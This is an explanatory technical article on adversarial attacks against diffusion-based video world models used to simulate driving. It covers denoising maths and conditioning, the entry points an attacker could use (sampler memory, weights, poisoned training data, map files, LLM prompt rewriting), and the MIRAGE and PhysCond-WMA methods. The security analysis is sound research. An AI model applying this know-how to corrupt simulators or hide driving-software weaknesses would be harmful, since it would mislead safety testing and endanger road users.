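# Adversarial attacks on diffusion-based video world models for driving simulation

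## How a diffusion model generates driving video

A video world model generates future video of a scene from the scene's present state and inputs such as a map, a route or an action. In driving, the model generates what a car's cameras would record next if, for example, the car turned left or a van cut in ahead of it. Developers of self-driving cars use this footage to train and test their software because rare and dangerous situations are hard to film. Many of these models are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps until a video is left.

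Since early 2026, researchers have shown that small, deliberate changes to the denoising process, or to the inputs that steer it, can alter what the video shows while it still looks plausible. The arithmetic of one denoising step makes it easier to see why this works.

### Adding noise and taking it away

Most later work follows the recipe that Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave for images. In training, one takes a clean example x₀ and mixes it with random Gaussian noise e:

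xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · e

The index t is the noise level and runs from 1 to T. As t increases, aₜ falls from almost 1 to almost 0. Ho and colleagues set T to 1,000, and with their settings the last state keeps less than one per cent of the clean signal's amplitude. (Their notation for aₜ is ᾱₜ.) The network receives the noisy state xₜ and the level t, and estimates the noise. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared error ‖e − ê‖², where ê is the noise prediction. Because the formula gives xₜ directly for any t, a training step needs only one random t, not a simulation of the whole chain.

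For video, x₀ is usually a latent, a compressed numerical form of the pixels. In the driving model described in *GAIA-2* (Russell, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an encoder turns 24 frames of 448 by 960 pixels into a block of numbers 384 times smaller. The model denoises in this compressed form, and a decoder turns the result back into frames.

To generate something new, the sampler starts from pure noise and works downwards through the levels; this is reverse diffusion. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, gave a version with no randomness after the start. Each step has two lines:

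x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − aₜ) · ê) / √aₜ

xₜ₋₁ = √aₜ₋₁ · x̂₀ + √(1 − aₜ₋₁) · ê

The first line solves the mixing formula for the clean latent, using the network's predicted noise in place of the true noise. The resulting estimate is poor at high noise levels, so the second line mixes it with the same predicted noise at a slightly lower level, and the network predicts the noise again.

The sampler of Ho and colleagues adds fresh random noise at every step. Song and colleagues' sampler adds none, so the starting noise and the conditions together determine the video. It can also skip most of the noise levels, which made sampling 10 to 50 times faster in their tests. Because this sampler is deterministic, researchers studying attacks can run the model twice from the same noise, once with a disturbance and once without, and attribute any difference between the two videos to the disturbance.

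### Why errors persist, and why early ones matter most

If the noise prediction at some step is off by a small amount d, then by the first line above, the estimate of the clean latent shifts by √((1 − aₜ)/aₜ) times d in the opposite direction. That factor is about 10 near the noisy end, at aₜ = 0.01, and about 0.1 near the clean end, at aₜ = 0.99, so the same error shifts the estimate about a hundred times further early in sampling than late.

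Not all of the shift reaches the next state, because the second line mixes noise back in. But some does, and the next state is all that the sampler hands on. Song and colleagues rewrite the step in a form that makes the bookkeeping plain. With sₜ standing for √((1 − aₜ)/aₜ),

xₜ₋₁ / √aₜ₋₁ = xₜ / √aₜ − (sₜ − sₜ₋₁) · ê

After all the steps, the final latent equals the rescaled starting noise minus a weighted sum of every noise prediction, so an error in any prediction carries over into the final latent. The error also has an indirect effect, because it changes the state from which the network computes its next prediction. Later predictions may pull the video back towards what it would have been, or they may build on the shift as if it belonged to the scene. The formulas don't determine which, so one has to measure whether an error grows or fades.

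An early error also changes different features of the video than a late one does. In the image models of Ho and colleagues, large-scale features appeared first and details last. *Characterizing Motion Encoding in Video Diffusion Timesteps* (Baherwani, Ren and Shrivastava, 2025) provides the most careful measurement for video. The researchers took 76 videos and ran the denoising backwards to find starting noise that would reproduce each one. They then denoised again, but for part of the schedule they swapped in a caption that named a different subject. When the new caption applied from the first steps, it disrupted the original motion, even though only the subject of the caption had changed. When it was introduced later, below a noise level somewhere between 700 and 900 out of 1,000, the motion largely survived and the subject still changed. This held for three text-to-video models of quite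 different design.

*Beyond the Golden Data* (2026) finds the same split with a different method, comparing the gradients that damaged and undamaged clips produce in training. The gradients changed little at high noise levels when clips were blurred or compressed, and little at low noise levels when the frame order was shuffled, which ruins the motion.

*Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines the denoising process in more detail, though mostly through a single case, a falling basketball generated in 50 steps by Wan2.1, a general text-to-video model. In the first few steps, each frame held several competing positions for the ball, none of them stable. By about step 5, each frame had settled on one position. Once a few frames had settled, the others tended to align with them even where the settled position was physically absurd, so the ball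 hovered or bounced in mid-air. A small perturbation during those first steps could probably change which position is chosen, although the paper studied accidental errors, not attacks.

The point at which layout settles varies between models. *FreeViS* (2025) puts it at around the 20th step for a version of Wan that starts from an image. All of this evidence comes from general video models. A driving model typically receives a map and the positions of other vehicles, which fix much of the layout, so its layout may well settle at a different point.

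### Flow matching, and video made in pieces

Newer models, GAIA-2 and Wan2.1 among them, mostly replace the noise prediction with a velocity. The method is flow matching. It mixes data and noise along a straight line,

z(τ) = τ · x₀ + (1 − τ) · e

where τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (clean latent). The velocity along this line is v = x₀ − e, the direction from noise to data, and the network learns to predict it. A simple sampler starts at the noise and takes short steps of size h:

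z(τ + h) = z(τ) + h · v̂

The result is the starting noise plus the sum of all the steps, so errors carry over here too. When the steps are equal in size, each error has equal weight in that sum, so early errors are important because of what the early steps determine.

*BadWorld* (Shen, Cui and Yang, 2026), a study of attacks on interactive world models outside driving, measures time from data to noise and defines the velocity as e − x₀. Its formulas therefore look reversed compared with those here, but the method is the same.

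A single denoising run yields a clip of limited length. To go further, many world models work autoregressively: they generate the video in chunks, and each finished chunk becomes an input to the next. In symbols, for chunks z₁ to z_K, a starting image x and controls c₁ to c_K,

p(z₁, …, z_K | x, c₁, …, c_K) = ∏ p(zᵢ | z₁, …, zᵢ₋₁, x, cᵢ)

Sampling each factor on the right takes a complete denoising run. GAIA-2 generates video in overlapping windows, using frames it has already generated as context for new ones. *HelloWorld* (2026), a two-billion-parameter driving model, generates the frames within a block together and conditions each block only on earlier blocks and the controls. Interactive simulation largely requires this arrangement, because the model cannot condition on future frames that depend on actions the car has not yet taken.

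Generating video chunk by chunk gives errors a second route. In training, the model usually gets recorded footage as context, but in use its context is its own earlier output, including any mistakes. The HelloWorld team therefore also trains the model on deliberately corrupted context and on its own generated sequences, which makes it more robust to its mistakes but doesn't remove them. An error can still pass from step to step within a chunk and then from chunk to chunk. Shen and colleagues argue that this structure amplifies small perturbations over a long sequence.

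### How a map, a route or a sentence enters the network

The network described so far takes only the noisy latent and the noise level as input. A driving model also needs conditions, which are inputs that steer the generation, and these become extra arguments of the noise prediction. *DriveDreamer* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) uses most of the common ways of supplying them, and it is one of the two models that researchers have since attacked inside the denoising process.

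DriveDreamer's training data come from nuScenes, a public dataset of real driving that much of this field uses. It has 700 training scenes and 150 validation scenes of about 20 seconds each. Six cameras around the car filmed each scene at 12 frames per second, which gives roughly a million training frames. The dataset also includes an HD map, which is a detailed map of features such as lanes and crossings, and 3D boxes, which give the position, size and heading of each road user.

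The map is the most direct input. DriveDreamer draws three of the map's layers (lane boundaries, lane dividers and pedestrian crossings) as they would appear from the camera. Convolutional layers encode the drawing, and the model stacks the result onto the noisy latent, so each location in the latent is paired with the matching part of the encoded drawing.

Boxes take a longer way round. The model projects the eight corners of each box onto the image, which gives 16 numbers, and combines them with an encoding of the category, such as car or pedestrian. The resulting vector H joins the image features v through gated self-attention:

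v ← v + tanh(η) · TS(attention([v, H]))

TS keeps only the outputs that belong to the image, and the learned number η sets how much weight the boxes get. Text enters through cross-attention, which lets image features draw on the encoded words. In DriveDreamer, the text controls conditions such as weather and time of day. A starting image sets the scene's appearance.

DriveDreamer handles the route differently from the other inputs. It takes the car's planned motion as a series of speeds and yaw angles (the direction the car points), but the map and boxes for future moments do not exist yet, so a separate module, ActionFormer, predicts them. ActionFormer encodes the current map and boxes into a hidden state, updates that state once for each action, and decodes each updated state into map and box features for the video generator. A planned left turn therefore affects the video largely through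 the road layout that ActionFormer predicts.

*DriveDreamer-2* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the successor to DriveDreamer, starts from a text prompt, such as a sentence saying that a vehicle cuts in. A version of the language model GPT-3.5, fine-tuned on scripts that call a library of 18 functions, turns the sentence into paths for the car being driven and the other road users. A small diffusion model then draws a road map to fit those paths, and the video generator receives the map along with boxes derived from the paths. Changing a word in the prompt can therefore alter a truck's path and the road layout, whereas in DriveDreamer it might add rain.

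The video generator handles boxes more simply than before. It draws them onto the image plane and stacks them onto the latent along with the map, without a special attention layer. It lays the six camera views side by side as one wide picture and denoises them together, which keeps a car consistent as it passes from one view to the next. Masking different parts of that picture lets the same network work from the first frame of all six cameras, from the front camera's video alone, or from no images. When the first frame is given, the next frames closely resemble the recorded ones, but with no images, the colours of the cars and the buildings along the street come out quite different, even with the same map and boxes.

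### The vocabulary of attacks

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a model's input, computed to make the model fail. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published the classic example in 2014. They added a pattern too faint for people to notice to a photograph of a panda, and an image classifier labeled the result a gibbon with high confidence.

An attacker typically computes the perturbation δ from the gradient, which measures how the model's output responds to each input value, and shifts all the values at once in the harmful direction. Attackers usually cap the change to keep it invisible. Shen and colleagues, for instance, require ‖δ‖∞ ≤ η, which means that no input value may change by more than a small limit η. For a photograph, this cap is a reasonable proxy for whether people would notice the change. It is a much weaker proxy when the perturbation is added to encoded map features,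 which nobody looks at. In that case, the attack is stealthy if the finished video looks normal.

A white-box attacker has access to the model's weights and gradients. Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026) assume this access when they attack DriveDreamer and DriveDreamer-2 in *When World Models Dream Wrong*, though their attacker cannot retrain the model. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs, a weaker but often more realistic position.

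A targeted attack is meant to produce specific false content, such as an extra pedestrian or a traffic light of the wrong colour, while an untargeted attack is meant only to make the output wrong. A classifier's output can be checked against the photograph's correct label, but a world model has no single correct output because many futures are compatible with one starting image. Each study therefore has to set its own criterion for success, so attack success rates from different studies are not directly comparable.

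### What FID and FVD measure, and what they miss

Two scores recur in nearly every paper on generated driving video. For FID (Fréchet Inception Distance), one passes a set of real images and a set of generated ones through a recognition network and compares the statistics of the features that come out. If m and S are the mean and covariance of the features, with r for real and g for generated,

FID = ‖m_r − m_g‖² + Tr(S_r + S_g − 2(S_r S_g)^½)

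FVD (Fréchet Video Distance) applies the same formula to features from a network that processes whole clips, so it also responds to motion. Lower is better for both. Zhao and colleagues report these values on the nuScenes validation scenes:

| Model | Images given as a condition | FID | FVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveDreamer | none | 26.8 | 353.2 |
| DriveDreamer | first frame, all cameras | 14.9 | 340.8 |
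| DriveDreamer-2 | none | 25.0 | 105.1 |
| DriveDreamer-2 | front camera's video | 18.4 | 74.9 |
| DriveDreamer-2 | first frame, all cameras | 11.2 | 55.7 |

When given the first frame, DriveDreamer and its successor produce individual frames that look about equally real, and their FID scores are fairly close. DriveDreamer's motion is much worse, which puts the two models very far apart on FVD. Most of that gap exists because DriveDreamer was built from an image generator, while its successor was built from a video generator.

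FID and FVD compare sets of images or clips, and neither measures whether an individual video matches the map, boxes or starting image that were supposed to determine it. Guo and colleagues show a generated rainy street in which an attack turned a green light red. Red lights are common in real footage, so a frame with a red light is statistically as good as one with a green light. Across their experiments, the attacks raised FID by about 9% and FVD by about 3.9% on average. For comparison, withholding the first frame from DriveDreamer-2 more than doubles its FID.

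The colour of the traffic light determines whether a driving system should stop the car. Comparing the video with the map would not help much to check the colour, because DriveDreamer's map layers contain no traffic lights. If the light is visible in the starting image, that image is the only condition that records its colour. GAIA-2 accepts the state of the traffic lights as an input, so a checker can at least compare the video with that input.

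## Where generated video is used, and where an attacker could enter

The harm from a false red light depends on how the developer uses the video. The video could be used in a training set, a scored test, or a simulation where the car brakes for the light and changes everything that happens afterwards.

### What developers say they use it for

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, presented the Waymo World Model in February 2026. By then its cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver, and the company says the same software drives billions of miles in simulation. The model generates camera images and lidar data, which are distances measured with lasers. Engineers control it with driving actions, text, and a scene layout that sets the roads, the traffic signals and what other road users do. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac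 with floating furniture, and a broken-down truck blocking the road. Engineers can also use a recorded drive to test whether the car could safely have kept going where it yielded.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes how the company uses simulation to train and test its driving software. The software practises in the simulator and receives rewards or penalties for its actions (reinforcement learning). When a separate evaluation model, the Critic, flags poor driving on the road, Waymo generates better alternatives, trains the software on them and tests the result in the simulator before deployment. A fault in the simulator could therefore affect both what the software learns and whether Waymo notices that it has learned the wrong thing.

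Wayve, the British company behind GAIA-2, launched GAIA-3 in December 2025, mainly for evaluating driving software. James (2025) reports in *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* that it has 15 billion parameters, twice as many as GAIA-2, and was trained on ten times as much data. Developers can use it to try dangerous what-if variants offline, or to repeat a test for a vehicle with a different camera arrangement. Wayve reports that GAIA-3's results closely matched those from real driving in early studies. It is also working with the University of Warwick on DriveSafeSim, a government-funded project to validate the use of such models in safety evaluation, so how far to trust them is still an open question.

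The chip maker NVIDIA supplies world models for others to build on. On 31 May 2026 it released Cosmos 3 in versions of 16 and 64 billion parameters, with the weights, the training scripts and several datasets. The company recommends the model for generating video of rare events and provides code for adapting it to autonomous driving. The technical report, *Cosmos 3* (2026), also lists "better closed-loop training environments" as a goal. According to NVIDIA's *10M Downloads and Counting*, developers and researchers have downloaded Cosmos models ten million times, but downloads are a poor measure of how many driving companies rely on the models.

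*HelloWorld*, a system from September 2026, starts from the weights of an earlier NVIDIA model, Cosmos-Predict2.5. Its team edited recorded scenes so that, for example, a pedestrian steps out from in front of a parked bus. They also connected the model to Alpamayo 1.5, an open-source driving model, and ran the two together. They caution that "[g]enerated observations do not constitute a validated closed-loop simulator." One reason is that HelloWorld does not model how other traffic reacts to the car.

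### Which of these are diffusion models

An attack on the denoising process only makes sense if the model denoises, and not every developer has said whether its model does.

Cosmos 3 is the clearest case of a diffusion-based model. Its model card, NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026), describes a diffusion transformer that produces video by iterative denoising, and the sample code uses 35 steps. HelloWorld uses rectified flow, a form of flow matching. Its full version takes 20 steps, but the team distilled it into a four-step version for the runs with Alpamayo. Guo and colleagues did not test their attack on a model with so few steps, so its effect on such models is unknown.

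Russell and colleagues describe Wayve's GAIA-2 as a latent diffusion world model. The newer GAIA-3 may well work the same way, but James's account covers its size, data and uses, not how it generates video.

Waymo built its model on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind, and doesn't say whether the result is a diffusion model. Genie 2 was a latent diffusion model, according to *Game Worlds on Tap*. Genie 3 generates each frame autoregressively, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent*, but so do some diffusion models, so neither fact settles the question. Applying a result from DriveDreamer to Waymo's simulator therefore means guessing about the simulator's design as well as its security.

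### What a corrupted video could do

When generated video serves as extra training data, an attack can teach the car's software something false. Suppose a developer generates a clip from a set of 3D boxes and then reuses the boxes as labels for training a detector. If an attack removes a pedestrian from the picture but leaves the box in place, the detector trains on an empty stretch of road labeled "pedestrian". If the attack adds a pedestrian who has no box, the detector learns to ignore people who look like that. Guo and colleagues measured a drop of about 4% in detection performance after adding attacked videos to a training set. Such damage can outlast the attack because developers copy and reuse datasets. However, false clips are mixed with much more correct footage, so a handful would probably do little unless they all taught the same mistake.

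An open-loop test compares the path the software plans with the path in a recording, so a corrupted video produces a wrong score. If the recorded car drove through a green light but the generated video shows red, a good planner stops and loses marks. It is more dangerous when a flawed planner passes. Suppose the recorded car stopped for a cyclist half hidden behind a van, and the planner tends to miss such cyclists. If an attack adds a red light to the video, the planner stops for the light, its path matches the recording, and it passes a test it should have failed.

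In both of these uses, the planner's response doesn't affect the video, which is unrealistic, so developers want closed-loop simulation. Gasgoo's *Is the World Model the Next Big Test* (2026) reports how Wang Liang of the Chinese company Baidu explained the problem when he presented Apollo World, the company's world model. In a replay of a recorded drive, the other vehicles follow their recorded paths. If new software changes lanes a second earlier than the old software, the traffic around it doesn't respond, and the test is worthless from then on. Wang wants the world model to act as an "examiner verifying the safety of driverless driving", not just produce convincing video.

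HelloWorld's runs with Alpamayo show the loop in its simplest form. After each chunk of video zᵢ, the driving model π plans the path cᵢ₊₁ that steers the next chunk:

cᵢ₊₁ = π(zᵢ)

A false object in z₃ thus affects z₄ both directly, because z₃ is part of the context, and through the path that the driving model chose in response. After a few rounds, the car may be in a different lane at a different speed, meeting situations that would not otherwise have arisen. By then there is no recording to compare the video with, so the original error is hard to find. An attacker who wanted to hide a weakness could instead keep the difficult situation from arising.

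Driving software that does well in simulation still faces other checks. Yang Ze, who leads Baidu's world model team, says each new version is tested on real roads for more than 700,000 kilometres on average, with a human safety operator on board. Waymo's cars run separate software that checks the paths their main model produces. These checks would catch many gross faults, but they are probably weakest for the rare events that generated video is meant to supply, such as a child running into the road, because nobody can schedule those on a public street. Baidu also hopes Apollo World will reduce the cost and risk of road testing.

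### Where an attacker could get in

An attacker could enter through the sampling code and memory on the simulation servers, the model's weights, its training data, the map and box files, the starting images or the prompts. These entry points are listed from most to least access required.

Guo and colleagues' attack on DriveDreamer needs the most access. They present it as a perturbation of the map and box conditions, but in their formulas it changes the noise prediction at each step while the model is running. To do this inside a company, someone has to change the sampling program or the memory it uses. An engineer on the simulation team could do it, as could an intruder who had broken into the servers, or a software supplier. For example, NVIDIA's model card offers a ready-made container for running Cosmos 3, and a developer who uses it runs the denoising with outside code.

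An attacker who can read a model's weights but not change them can still compute gradients, prepare a white-box attack privately and deliver it later through an image or a map. Open models give everyone this access, since NVIDIA describes them as models that anyone can download, inspect and modify. Changing the weights that a particular company uses is harder. An outsider could publish an altered copy that somebody might then use, while an insider could swap the file. If a developer then trains the model further, as the HelloWorld team did with Cosmos-Predict2.5, the training might unknowingly erase a planted fault, or the fault might survive. An attack prepared on the public weights also may or may not work after further training, because the model has changed since the attacker studied it.

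More people can tamper with the training data, but such an attack is harder to aim. In the first stage of HelloWorld's training, only 35.1% of the video clips came from the team's own vehicles. The rest came from third-party collections of general video, the largest of which supplied 27.1%. The Cosmos 3 model card lists 340 million samples of YouTube video. Anyone can upload a video to YouTube, but an uploader cannot make NVIDIA select it, and one clip among 340 million has almost no influence. Someone who maintains a smaller collection, labels driving footage as a contractor, or supplies the captions is in a better position. Both teams had Qwen models write captions, more than a billion of them for Cosmos 3, so a fault in the captioning model could affect a large part of the data at once. NVIDIA filters its data for anomalies and physically implausible interactions, among other things, but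 a poisoned clip need not look implausible. Researchers have poisoned training data in this way to make a rider disappear from a model's predicted future.

A map supplier, a labelling contractor or anyone who can edit a company's library of test scenarios could alter the map and box files. HelloWorld turns these files into simple drawings for each camera, with lane lines, kerbs, signs, traffic lights and coloured boxes. An attacker can move a box in the file without using gradients, and the model is designed to draw the vehicle where the box is. The edit may be hard to spot because HelloWorld's preparation software can work from maps, object positions, the car's route and the camera calibration alone, so there may be no original footage to compare with the map. Editing a file gives an attacker less control than access to the server's memory, because the file must still pass through the ordinary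 encoder, whereas someone with memory access can set the encoded features to any values. HelloWorld also has no guaranteed rule for which input takes priority when the text, the route and the layout contradict one another, so the result of changing only one is uncertain.

Starting images can come from much further away. Waymo's model can convert video from a dashcam, phone or another ordinary camera into a simulation of what Waymo's cameras and lidar would record, and its examples come from Norway, Death Valley and a national park in Utah. Waymo doesn't say that it accepts footage from strangers. If a developer did accept such footage, the person who filmed it could add a perturbation without access to the developer's computers. Computing an effective perturbation would still require gradients from the model or a similar one, or a great many attempts.

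An attacker needs the least access to tamper with prompts. The developer's own engineers normally write them, but another system can rewrite them before they reach the video generator. NVIDIA advises users of Cosmos 3 to have short prompts rewritten into a detailed, structured form first, and its example uses Claude Opus 4.6, a language model that Anthropic runs on its own servers. Anyone able to interfere with the rewriting could add a detail that the engineer never asked for. In a system like DriveDreamer-2, that detail could be a truck cutting in.

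### If the attacker controls the sampler, why not replace the video?

An attacker who controls the sampling code doesn't seem to need an adversarial attack. They could replace the generated video or change the test scores.

An attacker who replaces the video needs a substitute that agrees across six or seven cameras, follows the requested route and fits the frames that came before. In a closed-loop simulation, the substitute must also respond to whatever the car does next, which no prepared video can do. If the attacker disturbs the generator instead, it still does all of this, and only the part of the video that the attacker cares about changes. The result may also pass for one of the model's ordinary mistakes, whereas a substituted file is evidence of tampering if anyone finds it.

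An attack could go unnoticed because nobody can watch billions of simulated miles. Guo and colleagues point out that manual checking is expensive at scale and that automatic screening by language models may miss subtle changes. Some checking clearly happens, since James reports that GAIA-3 has cut the rejection rate for synthetic tests to a fifth, but his article does not give the grounds for rejection. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, concludes that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for evaluating a world model for safety-critical use. Weak checking helps clumsy attacks as well as subtle ones. Subtlety helps an attacker most where review would catch a crude substitute but miss a wrong traffic light.

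The objection still applies in a different form. An insider with access to the sampler could leave the saved request untouched and alter the conditions just before the model reads them, adding or deleting a pedestrian's box. The model would then produce a natural-looking, responsive video of the wrong scene, while the log would still contain the original boxes. This requires no gradients or optimisation, so Guo and colleagues' method is more useful mainly when no condition controls what the attacker wants to change, such as the colour of a traffic light in DriveDreamer. Waymo's scene layout includes the state of the signals, so an insider there could set a light to red by editing the layout.

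The objection largely holds for an attacker who controls the sampler. It is much weaker for a map supplier, a person who publishes altered weights or the owner of a dashcam, because none of them can replace the finished video. They have to rely on the model to turn a change in its inputs or weights into a false scene. Because Guo and colleagues intervened during sampling, their experiment is evidence of how sensitive the generator is, but it doesn't show that these outsiders could succeed.

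Guo and colleagues demonstrated their attack on two research models and cite no case in which someone corrupted a company's driving simulator this way. A real case might be hard to recognise, because generated videos contain many errors even without an attack.

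## An attack inside the denoising process of DriveDreamer: the method

Guo and colleagues named their attack PhysCond-WMA, for Physical-Conditioned World Model Attack. At each denoising step of DriveDreamer's video generation, the attack computes a gradient and uses it to alter the noise prediction, which slightly changes the sampler's resulting latent. Researchers had already used this operation to make diffusion models generate what people asked for, and later to produce images that fool classifiers. The earlier work explains most of the attack's formulas and provides a way to check their signs.

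### Steering a diffusion model with a gradient

Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, wanted a diffusion model to draw a chosen class of object, and to draw it well. They trained a separate classifier on noisy images, so that it could take a half-finished image xₜ and estimate the probability p(y | xₜ) that the image belongs to class y. The gradient of log p(y | xₜ) gives the direction in which small changes to the image raise this probability fastest. Their method, classifier guidance, feeds that gradient to the sampler through the noise prediction:

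ê′ = ê − √(1 − aₜ) · ∇ log p(y | xₜ)

The sampler then takes its usual step with ê′ in place of ê.

The minus sign comes from Bayes' rule. The probability of a noisy image given class y is proportional to p(xₜ) · p(y | xₜ), so the gradient of its logarithm is ∇ log p(xₜ) + ∇ log p(y | xₜ). The diffusion model supplies the first term, which is approximately −ê / √(1 − aₜ). It points away from the predicted noise because, roughly, removing some of the noise makes a noisy image more probable. Multiplying the sum by −√(1 − aₜ) turns it back into a noise prediction and gives the formula above. Subtracting a quantity's gradient from the noise prediction therefore raises that quantity, while adding the gradient lowers it. *Back to the Feature* (2025), which explains the decisions of video classifiers, gives the same formula with the same sign.

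*Generative Models* (2026) points out that guidance made the images much better but less varied. The book calls the classifier's term the "adversarial gradient", aptly, because someone attacking a classifier would start from the same gradient. Dhariwal and Nichol were aware of the risk, but report that they could make the gradient ten times stronger "without obtaining adversarial examples", probably in part because training on noisy images had made their classifier harder to fool.

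### Using a diffusion model to fool a classifier

Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, replaced the helpful classifier with one that they wanted to fool. They were after images that people would call a mushroom, for example, but that the classifier would assign to some other class y_a. A diffusion model draws the mushroom in the usual way, and after each denoising step the attack moves the result a little towards y_a:

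x*ₜ₋₁ = xₜ₋₁ + σₜ² · s · ∇ log p_f(y_a | xₜ₋₁)

Here p_f is the probability that the attacked classifier gives, σₜ² is the variance of the random noise in that step, and s sets the strength (0.7 in the experiments on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs). The gradient has a plus sign because the attack adds it directly to the latent. Once the image is complete, the attack uses the classifier's output on it to adjust the starting noise, then repeats the whole process. After five rounds, 99.8% of the images fooled a standard classifier, while FID rose from 12.3 to 16.2.

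*AdvDiffuser* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar attack, which changes the predicted clean image at each step and uses a mask to protect the regions that matter most for recognising the object. According to the survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), it fooled even leading hardened classifiers almost every time. Dai and colleagues measured a much worse FID for it, 26.8, and attribute this to its cruder way of injecting gradients, though they had to write their own version of AdvDiffuser for the comparison.

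Dai and colleagues found a weakness in their own method that matters for the driving attack. An ordinary classifier is trained on clean images and works poorly on very noisy ones, so its gradient is of little use in the early denoising steps. A diffusion model settles the layout during those steps, so an attack that takes its gradient from a network trained on clean images is weakest when it could change the output most.

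Li, He and colleagues (2025), in *AdvAD*, went further and dropped the diffusion network altogether. They start from a real photograph, mix it with a fixed noise e, and run the denoising formula backwards with e itself as the noise prediction. Left alone, this simply returns the photograph. At each step, however, they change the noise prediction to e − δₜ, where δₜ comes from the gradient of the classifier under attack. They prove that the result is

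x_adv = x_original + Σ (sₜ − sₜ₋₁) · δₜ

with sₜ = √((1 − aₜ)/aₜ), as before. This is the weighted sum of noise predictions that a deterministic sampler always produces, but only the attack's contribution is left in it. Li and colleagues cap every δₜ, and the cap guarantees that no pixel of the final image differs from the original by more than a chosen limit. An attack on a real diffusion model can have no such simple guarantee, because the network sees each altered latent and changes its later predictions in response.

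### Searching for road surfaces that fool a map builder

In all of this work, the attacker uses the diffusion model to attack some other network, and this was still true when the technique reached driving. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (Wang, Song and colleagues, May 2026) uses a driving-scene generator to attack MapTR, a network that draws a map of road boundaries, lane dividers and crossings from a car's six cameras. The method, called MIRAGE, uses MagicDrive as its generator, a diffusion model that produces matching images for all six cameras from a road layout, a text prompt and the camera positions.

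MIRAGE doesn't add a gradient to each denoising step. It searches for a better place to start:

1. It encodes the six real camera images into latents z₀ and adds a perturbation δ to them, which is zero at first.
2. It mixes in a moderate amount of noise and lets MagicDrive run only the last 6 of its 20 denoising steps, so most of the original scene survives. The noise stays the same from one round to the next, as otherwise the search would be chasing a moving target.
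3. It decodes the result into six images, runs MapTR on them, and computes a loss that is low when MapTR makes the desired mistake.
4. It follows the gradient of the loss back through MapTR, the decoder and the denoising steps to δ, changes every value of δ by 0.05 in the helpful direction, and clips it to the range from −0.5 to 0.5.

After 30 rounds, the images show the same streets with different shadows or wet patches. MagicDrive receives the correct road layout throughout, so that it doesn't move the lanes. Another loss term uses CLIP, a model that compares images with text, to steer the changes towards descriptions such as "a road with shadows" and away from warped buildings and odd skies. Wang and colleagues also tried perturbing the encoded text prompt, but this tended to change the whole scene.

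On 100 nuScenes scenes, MIRAGE cut the number of road boundaries that MapTR detected from 8.14 per scene to 3.44, a 57.7% reduction. Ordinary pixel noise removed more of them, 72%. But a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, undid about 81% of the damage from pixel noise and only 36% of the damage from MIRAGE. Only MIRAGE could make MapTR detect boundaries that weren't there, adding 1.88 per scene. Realism was judged by two vision-language models, with no human raters. They rated 80% and 84% of MIRAGE's images realistic, compared with about 97% and 98% of untouched nuScenes images.

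Wang and colleagues also report that MIRAGE corrupted 96% of the planned paths. That figure is not very informative, because an adversarial patch that removed only 19% of the boundaries corrupted 95%. A more informative measure is how often the planned path left the road, which was 52% of the time with MIRAGE, 39% with the patch, and up to 28% on unaltered nuScenes scenes picked for MapTR's worst mistakes.

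The team then drew rough copies of two of the patterns in chalk on a closed university road and drove over them with roof-mounted cameras. With the first pattern, a lane divider vanished from MapTR's map, and with the second, a false crossing appeared. The trial covered only one location, but it shows that such an attack produces a pattern that can be put on a real road without further use of the diffusion model. MagicDrive itself worked as designed throughout. Someone attacking a generator instead wants to corrupt the video itself and doesn't need to mark a road.

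### What PhysCond-WMA tries to do

PhysCond-WMA targets the generator. Guo and colleagues' white-box attacker intervenes during generation without changing the model's weights. Comparing the model file with the developer's original would therefore show no difference, and the next video would be normal unless the attacker intervened again.

The objective has three parts: a small perturbation, preserved video quality, and content close to a target picture that the attacker chooses. To make the target picture, Guo and colleagues mask part of a clean frame and use SDXL, a public image generator, to fill in the masked area from a text description (inpainting). One example prompt is for a large yellow "SLOW DOWN" sign on a silver pole beside a campus road. Another is for a silver sedan driving away in the nearest lane, with the light, the perspective and the rest of the street unchanged.

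The attack measures how close a latent is to the target with SSCD, a network that Pizzi and colleagues published in 2022 for finding copied images. SSCD turns each picture into a list of numbers, and similar lists suggest that one picture derives from the other. This is a slightly odd choice, because a copy detector should recognise a picture even after somebody has edited it, and the target is the original frame with one object added. The original and the target may well score as near-copies before the attack begins, which would leave only a weak gradient pointing to the new sign or car. A detector trained to find the object itself might have given a clearer signal.

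The target is also a still image, while the output is a video from several cameras. Guo and colleagues say they tested only image targets and leave video and text targets to later work. The target therefore doesn't specify how the silver sedan should move after it appears, so the generator has to supply the motion.

### The first stage: protecting the picture

The attack has two stages and runs over 25 denoising steps. In the first stage, it changes the noise prediction to

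ê′ = ê + 0.1 · ∇L

The loss L measures the difference between the attacked latent x′ₜ and the undisturbed latent xₜ. The sampler then denoises x′ₜ with ê′. By the classifier guidance rule, adding the gradient lowers L, so the first stage pulls the attacked video back towards a normal one without yet inserting anything. Once L falls below 0.15, the attack moves to its second stage.

The attack begins by reducing damage because, Guo and colleagues argue, the second stage needs a stable starting point, and a gradient applied to a poor latent tends to yield a poor picture. They chose the loss threshold for starting the second stage by experiment. At 0.20, the second stage began while the denoising was still too incomplete and the quality suffered, while at 0.10 the loss could get stuck before it reached the threshold.

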